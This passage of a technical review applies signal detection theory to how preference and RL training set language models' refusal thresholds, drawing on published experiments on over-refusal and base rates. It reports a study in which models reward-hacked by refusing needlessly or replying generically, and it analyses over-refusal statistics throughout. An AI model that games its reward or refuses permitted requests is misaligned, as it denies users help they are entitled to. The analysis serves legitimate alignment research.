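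The other method is *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, whose analysis considers one prompt at a time. It scores each labelled output by its approval rate minus the average for the labelled outputs. If only answers are labelled and all answers count as one output, that output's score is zero. By the paper's Corollary 3.3, zero-score outputs change in the same proportion as unlabelled ones, so the policy would stay at the reference model. This stops unlabelled responses from gaining probability by accident, but it also means the model can't learn to refuse from complaints about answers alone.

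### Adding a partial answer

A real model can do more than answer fully or refuse. When asked about the locked phone, it might explain how to contact the manufacturer without saying how to get past the lock. Suppose the reference model gives this partial answer 50% of the time, a full answer 49% of the time and a refusal 1% of the time. Also suppose that nobody has labelled the partial answer.

The scores for refusing and answering in full can now fall together. With p = ½, β = 0.1 and λ_U doubled, the minimum of the cross-entropy loss keeps the odds of refusing rather than answering in full at 1 to 49, so the weights cancel in the odds. But both responses become about a thousand times rarer, and the model gives the partial answer 99.95% of the time, although no label marked it as desirable.

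Suppose the reference model gives a full answer 60% of the time, a partial one 39% and a refusal 1%. If raters label all three responses equally often and approve each half the time, no unlabelled response is left to gain probability. A heavier λ_U then initially makes the full answer more likely and the other two less likely.

If only full answers have labels, the probability they lose needn't go to refusals. Suppose the reference model gives a full answer 90% of the time, a partial answer 9% and a refusal 1%. Even if training nearly eliminates full answers, the refusal rate stays below 10%, because the partial answer is nine times as likely as the refusal at the start and its probability grows by at least the same factor.

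DPO has the same gap in its control, because its formula fixes only how likely one response is relative to the other. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), a version of the *C2-DPO* paper, gives an example with β = 1 in which the reference model assigns 2% to the preferred output and 1% to the rejected one. If the target preference is 10 to 1, every policy that makes the preferred output 20 times as likely as the rejected one has the lowest possible loss. Probabilities of 40% and 2% qualify, and so do 0.1% and 0.005%. The second solution printed in the paper has a ratio of only 5, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the preferred output is a refusal, the model could refuse 40% of the time or almost never.

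*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update can shift probability to other outputs, particularly ones that were already likely. Longer training may not reverse this. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three.

Im and colleagues add a penalty that discourages changes in the total probability of the preferred and rejected outputs. In their example, a reference model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and raters compare only the first two. With the penalty, the policy can learn the preference while the third output stays at 0.3. In the phone example, a penalty that kept the total exactly fixed would link answering to refusing much more tightly, since any probability lost by one would go to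 the other. It would also cap refusals at 50%, because the partial answer would keep the other half. Im and colleagues train with a version that uses length-normalised probabilities, which doesn't necessarily keep the true total fixed.

These calculations assume the model can adjust each kind of response separately. That assumption fails in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where similar outputs overlap inside the model and an update to one changes the others. Squeezing alone should have increased refusals, since the models already refused most harmful prompts. But the refusal rate fell, even when training used only pairs of refusals or only pairs of non-refusals. The simple model can illustrate how a boundary might affect refusals, but it can't be used to reliably predict the size or even the direction of the effect in a real network.

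### When moving the boundary moves the refusal criterion

In the simple model, changing δ or the label weights shifts the refusal criterion only under fairly narrow conditions. One such condition is unbalanced labels. If nearly all the labels for both harmful and harmless requests are on answers, raising δ makes the model refuse both less often, which raises c. If nearly all are on refusals, raising δ makes it refuse more often. Both effects require probability to move between the answer and the refusal in the pair, not to or from a partial answer.

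The other route needs labels on both responses, few likely alternatives to them, and training outputs that don't come from the policy itself. The reference model must also favor the same choice, answering or refusing, on both harmful and harmless requests. If it instead already refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, and raters are evenly split on the borderline cases of each kind, lowering δ would strengthen both tendencies. The hit rate would rise and the false alarm rate would fall, so measured d' would increase even though only the position of a threshold had changed in training.

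## How often harmful requests appear in training and in use

Changing the label weights or the loss boundary shifts the refusal criterion only under narrow conditions. Changing the mix of prompts seems a more direct way to shift it, because the best criterion depends on how common harmful requests are. Experiments partly support this, but which harmless prompts a developer adds can matter more than how many.

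### Three different base rates

"Base rate" can mean any of three shares:

- the share of training labels that are thumbs-up;
- the share of training prompts that are harmful;
- the share of requests in use that are harmful.

Suppose a developer gathers 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and raters label one refusal and one answer for each. If the raters always approve exactly one of the two, half of the labels are thumbs-up. That would still be true with 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The developer can't tell from the share of harmful prompts or the share of thumbs-up labels how many of the finished assistant's users will ask for something harmful.

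The share of thumbs-up labels works like a label weight. In a loss that sums over examples, doubling the number of thumbs-down labels has the same effect as doubling λ_U, which can raise or lower the refusal rate. The share of harmful prompts in training is closer to the base rate in signal detection theory. The share of harmful prompts in use has no effect on training, but it determines which criterion would have been best.

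### Changing the mix moves the intercept

Suppose a logistic regression estimates whether a request with features x is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are:

log[P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x)] = log[p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] + log(harmful share / harmless share)

The first term on the right is the evidence from the request. The second is the same for every request, so it is part of the intercept, the constant in the regression's score. Adding more harmful examples of the same kind changes this constant but not the weight on each feature.

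King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, used this property to make research on wars cheaper. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher can keep all the wars, sample a small fraction of the peaceful pairs, and then correct the intercept:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the share of wars in the world and ȳ is their share in the sample.

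If half of the training prompts are harmful but only 1% of requests in use are, the correction subtracts ln(99), or about 4.6, from the log-odds of harm. A request that the uncorrected model gives a 50% probability of being harmful drops to 1%, and one at 99% drops to 50%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, warn that classifiers' probabilities in general aren't valid when the class shares in use differ from those in training. An equivalent correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

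One can also correct the mix during training by multiplying the loss for each harmful example by τ/ȳ and for each harmless one by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In the example, these weights are 0.02 and 1.98. According to King and Zeng, correcting the intercept is slightly more efficient if the regression has the right form, but weighting can do better in large samples if it doesn't.

A training set can therefore contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic does, as long as the intercept is corrected. King and Zeng note that equal numbers of the two classes are close to optimal in many situations, because extra examples of the common class add less and less information.

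The formula for DPO's optimum implies a similar shift in a language model, although the model has no single intercept to edit. If a developer multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts by m, then for a request that could be of either kind, the log-odds that refusing is right rise by ln(m), and the refusal criterion c falls by ln(m)/d', whatever the value of β. With a d' of 2, going from equal numbers to nine harmful prompts for each harmless one lowers c by 1.1.

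This shift depends on ambiguity. The mix of harmful and harmless requests matters because the model has to generalise from features that both share. It wouldn't matter if raters could judge every prompt from its text alone and the model could learn the right response to each prompt separately.

The correction also assumes that the examples in each class are representative of that class. King and Zeng's example of a bad design compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The two groups differ both in having cancer and in having sought medical care, and the regression can't separate these differences. A better comparison group would be people who took the same test as the patients and turned out to be healthy.

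In safety training sets, a model can often tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by topic or style alone. For example, the harmful prompts may come from people trying to get harmful responses from a model, and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. Adding more general instructions doesn't show the model how to treat a harmless question that resembles the harmful ones.

### When thumbs-up and thumbs-down cover different topics

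The prompt weights in BCO address a related mismatch. Jung and colleagues describe an assistant that writes well but codes badly, so it gets thumbs-up labels mostly on writing prompts and thumbs-down labels mostly on coding prompts. Training on these labels could make replies about code less likely in general, without teaching the model what separates good code from bad.

BCO multiplies the loss for each thumbs-down example by:

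w(x) = p₊(x) / p₋(x)

The weight of a thumbs-down example is how common its prompt is in the thumbs-up set, divided by how common it is in the thumbs-down set. Suppose writing makes up 80% of the thumbs-up set and 20% of the thumbs-down set, and coding makes up the rest of each. Thumbs-down examples about writing then get a weight of 4, and those about coding get a weight of ¼. After weighting, writing makes up 80% of both sets.

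The small classifier that estimates these ratios predicts from the prompt whether its label is a thumbs-up, and the predicted odds are used as the weight. These odds equal the ratio only if there are as many thumbs-up examples as thumbs-down examples, as Jung and colleagues assume in their derivation. With 3,000 thumbs-down examples instead of 1,000, the odds for a writing prompt would be 800 to 600, giving a weight of 1.3 instead of 4. Every weight would be a third of its proper size, which is the same as cutting λ_U to a third. Applying King and Zeng's intercept correction to the classifier would fix this.

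The weights also affect refusals, because they give the thumbs-down data the same share of harmful prompts as the thumbs-up data. Suppose harmful prompts make up 2% of 1,000 thumbs-up examples and 20% of 1,000 thumbs-down examples, because the model often handles them badly. Each thumbs-down on a harmful prompt gets a weight of 0.1, and the overall share of harmful prompts falls from 11% to 2%. This removes most of the influence of the thumbs-down examples that show where the model goes wrong on harmful requests.

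Jung and colleagues' tests support using the weights to improve general quality, but they didn't measure refusals. The thumbs-up examples came mainly from one source of prompts and the thumbs-down examples mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels, KTO and unweighted BCO made a small model worse than its starting point on the source that supplied mostly thumbs-down, while BCO with the weights still improved it. The quality of the estimate also mattered, since averaging eight classifiers instead of using one raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 14.60% to 16.16%.

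### Changing the share of harmful prompts

Most experiments on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates refusals and answers, so they test the effect of the prompts, not of a loss boundary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues, who found that making refusals about 5% of the data was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 95% figure is roughly a hit rate, but it is given without a false alarm rate, which would measure how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

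Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, measured both. They trained a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful replies, and varied how much general instruction data they added. (They had turned to fine-tuning after three failed attempts with DPO. In one of these, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.)

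As general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mix, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 100% to 87.5%. Both rates should fall if the criterion, c, rises. The odds of harmful to harmless prompts in the mix fell from about 3.2 to 0.73, which should raise c by about 0.6 for a d' of 2.5. The measured rise was roughly that size, at about 0.9, from −0.7 to 0.2. But the test used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts for each version, so the agreement could easily be luck. At 60% general data, the model refused one more harmful prompt and two more harmless ones than at 50%.

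*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training sets of 2,400 examples each. One contained only harmful prompts, and the other was half harmful prompts and half harmless prompts that look dangerous. Trained on the all-harmful set, a Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe responses to 2.3% of harmful test prompts and refused 52.0% of harmless ones. Trained on the mixed set, it gave unsafe responses to 4.4% and refused 27.7%. Using all 19,000 examples from the all-harmful source instead of a random 2,400 changed little, with 2.0% unsafe responses and 49.2% false refusals. The share of harmful prompts therefore seems to matter more than their number, although Li and colleagues also chose the harmful prompts in the mixed set for their variety.

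The same share of safety examples in task-specific training can reduce or increase harmful answers, depending on the dataset the examples come from. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that after training on 7,168 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 31.0% of harmful prompts. Adding one safety example for every hundred problems, about 72 in total, cut this rate to 5.4% when the examples came from the Aegis dataset, but raised it to 67.7% when they came from BeaverTails. The researchers attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails.

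They then varied the ratio and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal, as would happen if the criterion fell. But adding more BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, and adding more Aegis examples sometimes did too, after an initial improvement. Within a dataset, harmful prompts that the model had previously answered were more effective than prompts it already refused, even with the same refusal text for all of them.

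### 248 matched prompts against 22,000 general ones

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that adding thousands of harmless prompts to training may not greatly reduce over-refusal, so the share of harmful prompts may not be all that matters. They fine-tuned models to refuse harmful prompts and compared two sources of harmless data: about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 248 prompts derived from the harmful training prompts.

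Xue and colleagues made the matched prompts by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. They call the matched prompts refusal triggers, because a model trained to refuse the harmful originals learns to refuse these too. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the matched prompts before training and all of them after training only on harmful prompts.

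The table shows results on JailbreakBench, which has matching harmful and harmless halves. Both starting models are "uncensored" versions that rarely refuse. The d' and c calculations treat a hit rate of 100% as 99.5%.

| Model and training | Harmless data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | – | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | General | 100% | 96% | 0.8 | −2.2 |
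| Llama 3, fine-tuned | Matched | 97% | 56% | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | – | 22% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | General | 100% | 90% | 1.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Matched | 99% | 75% | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | General | 100% | 67% | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Matched | 95% | 18% | 2.6 | −0.4 |

In all three comparisons, the matched prompts gave a higher criterion than the general ones. They also gave a higher d', but that increase is clear only in the first comparison. In the other two, it would disappear if the true hit rate behind a perfect score were 99.9% instead of 99.5%.

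Fine-tuning with the general data also made the Llama model refuse 95.75% of school mathematics problems and 99.1% of a set of database questions. With the matched data, it refused 0.99% and 5.4%. Neither kind of question looks dangerous, so harmless phrases left over from harmful prompts can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned to answer whatever resembled Alpaca and refuse everything else, much as researchers running King and Zeng's cancer study would mistake hospital visits for disease.

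In another test, Xue and colleagues kept the amount of harmless data the same but rewrote the matched prompts to be less like the originals before training on them. Refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55% with moderate rewriting and to 60% with heavy rewriting, while harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%. The harmless data became less effective because it was less similar to the harmful data.

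These figures come from searching for stock refusal phrases, which can overcount or undercount refusals. The paper says its method brings over-refusal below the starting level, but its results mostly contradict this. The fine-tuned Llama model, for example, refused 56% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts with matched data, compared with 10% before any training.

### Matched pairs near the boundary

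In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same topics. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts, kept the replies that a judge model confirmed as refusals, and trained the model on them without the instruction. After one attempt per prompt, about 20% of the prompts had no usable refusal, and these may have been the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced that to 0.2%.

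After four passes of training on about 40,000 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, the model's rate of unsafe responses on three general test sets fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on adversarial harmful prompts. That model's refusal rate on plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%.

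López-Ávila and colleagues also built pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one not. For example, one prompt asks about the role of Australia's border force in refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that the force deserves condemnation. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data greatly reduced false refusals on 1,539 held-out pairs. The table describes both experiments in terms of signal detection.

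| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% (safe responses) | 2.0% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Harmful political prompts only | 99.9% (safe responses) | 74.0% | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Without harmless halves of pairs | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| With harmless halves of pairs | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The first two rows are approximate. Their hit rates come from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and their false alarm rates from XSTest, so d' compares requests that differ in more than harmfulness. Both rows also count every safe response as a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that models often give safe answers without refusing, and that in one small model harmful responses became rarer while compliance rose. If the untrained Qwen model had refused 60% of the harmful prompts, its d' would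 be 2.3 and the apparent drop in d' would disappear, but the criterion would fall even further, from 0.9 to −1.8.

The last two rows are more reliable because they use refusals on both sides and a single judge. In these rows, the criterion rose and discrimination improved. Even with the added prompts, more than three quarters of the training data was harmful, so the mix alone does not easily explain the final criterion of 0.3.

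A similar test on two models, after twelve passes through the data, gave the same pattern. On the test pairs, d' rose from 1.2 to 2.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.1 to 1.4 for a distilled DeepSeek model. But false refusals on XSTest hardly changed, staying at 13.2% for Qwen and going from 18.0% to 19.2% for the DeepSeek model. Since the same method generated the training and test pairs, the models may partly have learned to recognise its phrasing, for instance that a prompt beginning with "Advocate" calls for a refusal.

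Other harmless data did reduce false refusals on XSTest. Prompts that used dangerous-looking words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in a question about games, helped. Replacing borrowed answers to general prompts with the model's own answers also helped, cutting false refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version. The prompts stayed almost identical, so neither the share of harmful prompts nor their topics can explain that drop.

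### When harmful requests are rare in use

Suppose 1% of requests to a finished assistant are harmful, and it refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 590 refusals, or 16%, are warranted.

In general, if π is the share of harmful requests, the share of refusals that are warranted is:

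π · H / [π · H + (1 − π) · FA]

The table applies this to a hit rate of 95%.

| Harmful requests in use | Warranted refusals, FA = 5% | Warranted refusals, FA = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

The 1% figure is an assumption. Safety test sets can't be used to estimate the real rate of harmful requests, because their makers choose the share of unsafe prompts, which is 44% in XSTest. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests detectors that use a model's internal activity, also cautions that its test sets don't estimate rates in real traffic.

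A false alarm rate of 5% is realistic for some filters. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of a guard model (a separate classifier that screens requests) blocked, on average, between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless text queries from real traffic. If such a filter also caught 95% of harmful requests, and these were 1% of the total, between 16% and 21% of its blocks would be warranted. An assistant's own false refusals can be much rarer. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.09% for Claude Opus 5 on its benign requests, and at that rate, under the same assumptions, 91% of refusals would be warranted.

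An assistant that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a d' of 3.3 and a criterion c of 0. Ideal training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would put the criterion there if both errors counted equally. If 1% of requests in use were harmful, correcting for that would raise c to 1.4. The assistant would then refuse about 70 requests in 10,000, 84% of them harmful, instead of 590. But it would also answer 40 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 5. A c of 0 is better than 1.4 if a harmful answer is more than about 14 times as bad as a false refusal, and it is the best possible criterion if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad.

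## What each kind of error costs

Choosing between a criterion of 0 and one of 1.4 requires deciding how many false refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and no dataset contains that number. Developers can try to build their own number into training, through the reward in reinforcement learning, or through label weights or a penalty on unsafe outputs in preference training. These tools often don't move the refusal criterion by the amount the number implies.

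### From payoffs to a threshold

Under the cost rule, a model should refuse when the probability of harm is above C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_answer). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version for classifiers, based on separate payoffs for all four outcomes. Each cost is then the payoff for the right response minus the payoff for the wrong one. Adding ten points to both payoffs for harmful requests therefore leaves the threshold unchanged, as does doubling all four payoffs.

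Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to discourage confident guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose tests that give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if q is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

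If we treat a refusal like "I don't know" and a harmful answer like a wrong one, the penalty of 9 gives the 10% refusal threshold from the earlier example. Kalai and colleagues want the test's instructions to state the confidence threshold t so that a model can adjust to it. In refusal training, the model usually has to infer from rewards or labels how bad each kind of error is.

### Two rewards with nearly the same threshold

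*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such payoffs in a reward for training models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to respond to questions about images. The table gives the points for refusing and answering under two of the paper's rewards, R1 and R2.

| Prompt's label | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
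| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Under R1, C_answer is 6 and C_refuse is 3, so refusing earns a higher expected reward when the probability that a prompt is risky is above 1/3. Under R2, they are 4.5 and 2.5, and the threshold is 0.36. But for ambiguous prompts, R1 gives 1.5 points more for refusing, whatever the image shows, while R2 gives 0.7 points more for answering.

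R2 also rewards content. It halves the scores in the table, which doesn't move the threshold, and gives a bonus of up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference reply.

The mix of training prompts created an incentive to refuse everything. In the "clean" training set, 234 of the 649 prompts (36%) were risky and the rest were benign. That share is just above both thresholds, so a model that couldn't tell risky prompts from benign ones would earn about 0.24 points more per prompt under R1 by refusing everything than by answering everything. In a second training set, which included 260 ambiguous prompts, this advantage would rise to 0.73 points. R2's scores for refusing and answering slightly favour answering everything in that set.

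Both rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word, which the table doesn't reflect. This lowers the threshold further because answers are usually longer than refusals. If an answer has 100 words and a refusal has 10, C_refuse under R1 drops from 3 to 2.1 and C_answer rises from 6 to 6.9. Refusing then has the higher expected reward when the probability of risk is above 23%, instead of 33%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues had a larger model judge whether each reply was "reward hacking", which covers needless refusals and generic or irrelevant replies. A reply doesn't count just because it is harmful. The table gives the share of replies judged to be hacking after training on the clean set.

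| Model size | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

R2 did better at every size, most likely because of the reward for content. The refusal threshold is nearly the same for both rewards, so it can't be the main reason. The clean set has no ambiguous prompts, so the reversed scores for those prompts can't be the reason either.

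A stock refusal shares few words with a reference answer. The content reward is 3 times the square root of the share of the reference's words that the reply uses. If a real answer uses half of them and a refusal uses 5%, the answer earns 2.12 points and the refusal earns 0.67. If refusals of risky prompts match their own references as well as real answers match theirs, the content reward adds 1.45 to the points lost to each kind of error. This raises the threshold from 0.36 to 0.42, ignoring the length penalty. The content reward also rewards the model for writing a relevant answer, which no choice of refusal threshold would do.

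Ambiguous prompts raised the hacking rate under both rewards. For the smallest model, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under R1 and from 25.5% to 30.6% under R2. Yao, Wang and colleagues blame flaws in the rewards near the line between safe and unsafe, and doubt that harder prompts alone explain the increase. But R2 rewards the model for answering ambiguous prompts, and the rate still rose almost as much as under R1. The test set for this comparison also included ambiguous prompts, so some of the increase may come from the test.

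The decline with model size fits signal detection theory without any change in how errors are weighted, since larger models may just be better at telling risky images from benign ones. For the clean set under R1, k is (415/234) × (3/6), or 0.89, so the best criterion is close to the midpoint. With that criterion, a model with a d' of 1 would refuse about 35% of benign prompts, and one with a d' of 2 about 17%. However, the hacking rate is only loosely comparable to a false alarm rate, and without a separate rate of harmful answers, it isn't clear whether R2 reduced safety along with needless refusals.

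A reward with a similar threshold had a much better outcome in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model could look up safety rules when it judged them relevant. On a harmful prompt, a safe reply earned 1.5 points and an unsafe one earned nothing. On a harmless but sensitive prompt, a safe answer earned 1.5 points and a refusal earned 0.5. A harmful answer therefore loses 1.5 points and a false refusal loses 1, so refusing scores higher on average when the probability that the prompt is harmful is above 0.4.

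Reinforcement learning cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average over-refusal rate from 15.0% to 4.3% and raised its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 97.2% to 99.0%. Both errors became rarer, so a change in threshold can't be the whole explanation. Part of the gain may come from familiar prompts, because the sensitive training prompts came from the same collection as the OR-Bench-Hard test set. Over-refusal fell from 43.8% to 5.2% on that set and from 12.4% to 5.6% on XSTest.

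### Label weights as attempted costs

Preference training has no table of payoffs, so the label weights λ_D and λ_U are the obvious place to put error costs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that:

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

Here n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They found the range by experiment, and think it works because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. They suggest a ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters more, as in preventing toxicity.

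In signal detection terms, KTO's all-or-nothing solution favours an output only if its frequency among desirable examples, divided by its frequency among undesirable ones, exceeds (λ_U · n_U) / (λ_D · n_D). The recommended range keeps this threshold between 2/3 and 1, however unbalanced the data are. With equal weights and ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, the threshold would be 10.

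This correction makes sense if the imbalance is an accident of data collection. But if ten in eleven of the model's outputs really are bad, the correction makes rejecting a good output count as 10 to 15 times as bad as accepting a bad one. Few developers would choose that ratio when a bad output could be dangerous, such as instructions for making nerve gas.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D with λ_U fixed at 1, training on equal numbers of examples with each label. Their tests measured how the weights affect capabilities but did not cover refusals.

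| λ_D | GSM8K (mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both tests. A λ_D of 1.33 is within the recommended range but lowered the reasoning score by 7 points, so the range is at best a starting point. A developer who raised λ_U relative to λ_D for safety might also lower the model's mathematics and reasoning scores.

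A more basic problem with using λ_U to weight harmful answers is that wrong refusals are undesirable too. Raising λ_U gives more weight to the thumbs-down on a recipe for nerve gas, but also to the thumbs-down on a refusal to give a soup recipe, so the two effects on the odds of refusing can cancel out.

### Weighting by type of error

A weight acts as an error cost only if it depends on what the label implies about refusing. A thumbs-up on a refusal and a thumbs-down on a harmful answer both imply that refusing was right, so both should get the weight C_answer. A thumbs-down on a refusal and a thumbs-up on an answer both imply that answering was right, so both should get the weight C_refuse.

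With these weights and the same assumptions as in the earlier derivation for cross-entropy, the ideal rewards satisfy:

r(refuse) − r(answer) = 2 · ln[ p · C_answer / ((1 − p) · C_refuse) ]

Here p is again the probability that refusing is right. (Like the earlier derivation, this one is not a published result.) The costs no longer cancel, and the difference is positive exactly when p is above C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_answer). The first update also goes in the right direction when the model has only two possible responses. It pushes the log-odds of refusing upwards with strength:

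(β/4) · [p · C_answer − (1 − p) · C_refuse]

The reference model's refusal rate, q, has dropped out. With ordinary label weights, it could reverse the direction of the push.

The reference model still affects how far training has to go. Suppose a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a false refusal and the reference model refuses 1% of the time. Under the cost rule, the model should refuse when p, the probability that answering is harmful, is above 0.10. At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, however, refusing becomes more likely than answering only when p reaches about 0.12 for β = 0.1, or about 0.26 for β = 0.5. With the same weights, KTO would eventually refuse whenever p is above 0.10, if there are only two responses and training doesn't stall.

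Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't contain enough information for this scheme. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was dangerous, or only that a soup recipe left out the salt. Giving both the weight C_answer would teach the model to refuse questions it answers badly, so developers need a separate label for harm.

### A cost model with a zero line

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected such labels. Their raters first marked each reply as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as unsafe otherwise. They then compared pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about becoming a serial killer, raters could prefer detailed advice on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness.

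The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model, a separate network whose score C(y) should be higher for more harmful replies. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, its loss is:

L = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

Here s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves the zero point undetermined. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary reply that has zero cost and lies exactly on the line between safe and unsafe. The outside option in Rho and Lee's model fixes the zero point of a reward in much the same way.

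This boundary has a fixed meaning, unlike an implicit reward of zero, but the policy still has to be trained to stay within it. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward under the condition that the average cost plus a constant d is at most zero. A larger d makes the condition stricter. A multiplier on the cost increases while the policy violates the condition and decreases when the average cost is below the limit. Developers therefore choose the average cost they will tolerate, and training adjusts the weight on harm to meet it.

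The average cost can satisfy the condition with d = 0 even when some replies are unsafe. For example, costs of −10, −10 and +15 average about −1.7, although the third reply is unsafe. The cost model also doesn't penalise needless refusals, because they count as safe. Only the reward model can penalise them, by scoring them as less helpful.

### SafeDPO's margin

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use the same kind of safety labels without a reward model or a cost model. They start from pairs ranked by helpfulness. If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, they swap the two, and if both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then train with DPO, but with an extra margin Δ when a safe reply is paired with an unsafe one. If u is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the loss for such a pair is:

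L = −log σ(u − Δ)

The margin moves the pair's boundary from a gap of zero to a gap of Δ. With Kim and colleagues' settings of β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, training would have to multiply the odds of the safe reply over the unsafe one by e^100, about 10^43, to reach that boundary. In practice, the margin mostly makes these pairs affect the model more strongly during training. At the start, it raises each pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to nearly 1, the maximum.

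Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ doesn't change the best policy. That policy never gives an unsafe reply, which amounts to an infinite penalty for harm, so a larger margin can't increase the penalty. Their proof treats every reply as definitely safe or definitely unsafe.

The margin does matter if raters disagree. Suppose a share p of them call an answer unsafe, and the rest call it safe and prefer it to a refusal. Minimising the average loss then makes refusing more likely than it was in the reference model when:

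p > 1 / (1 + 2σ(Δ))

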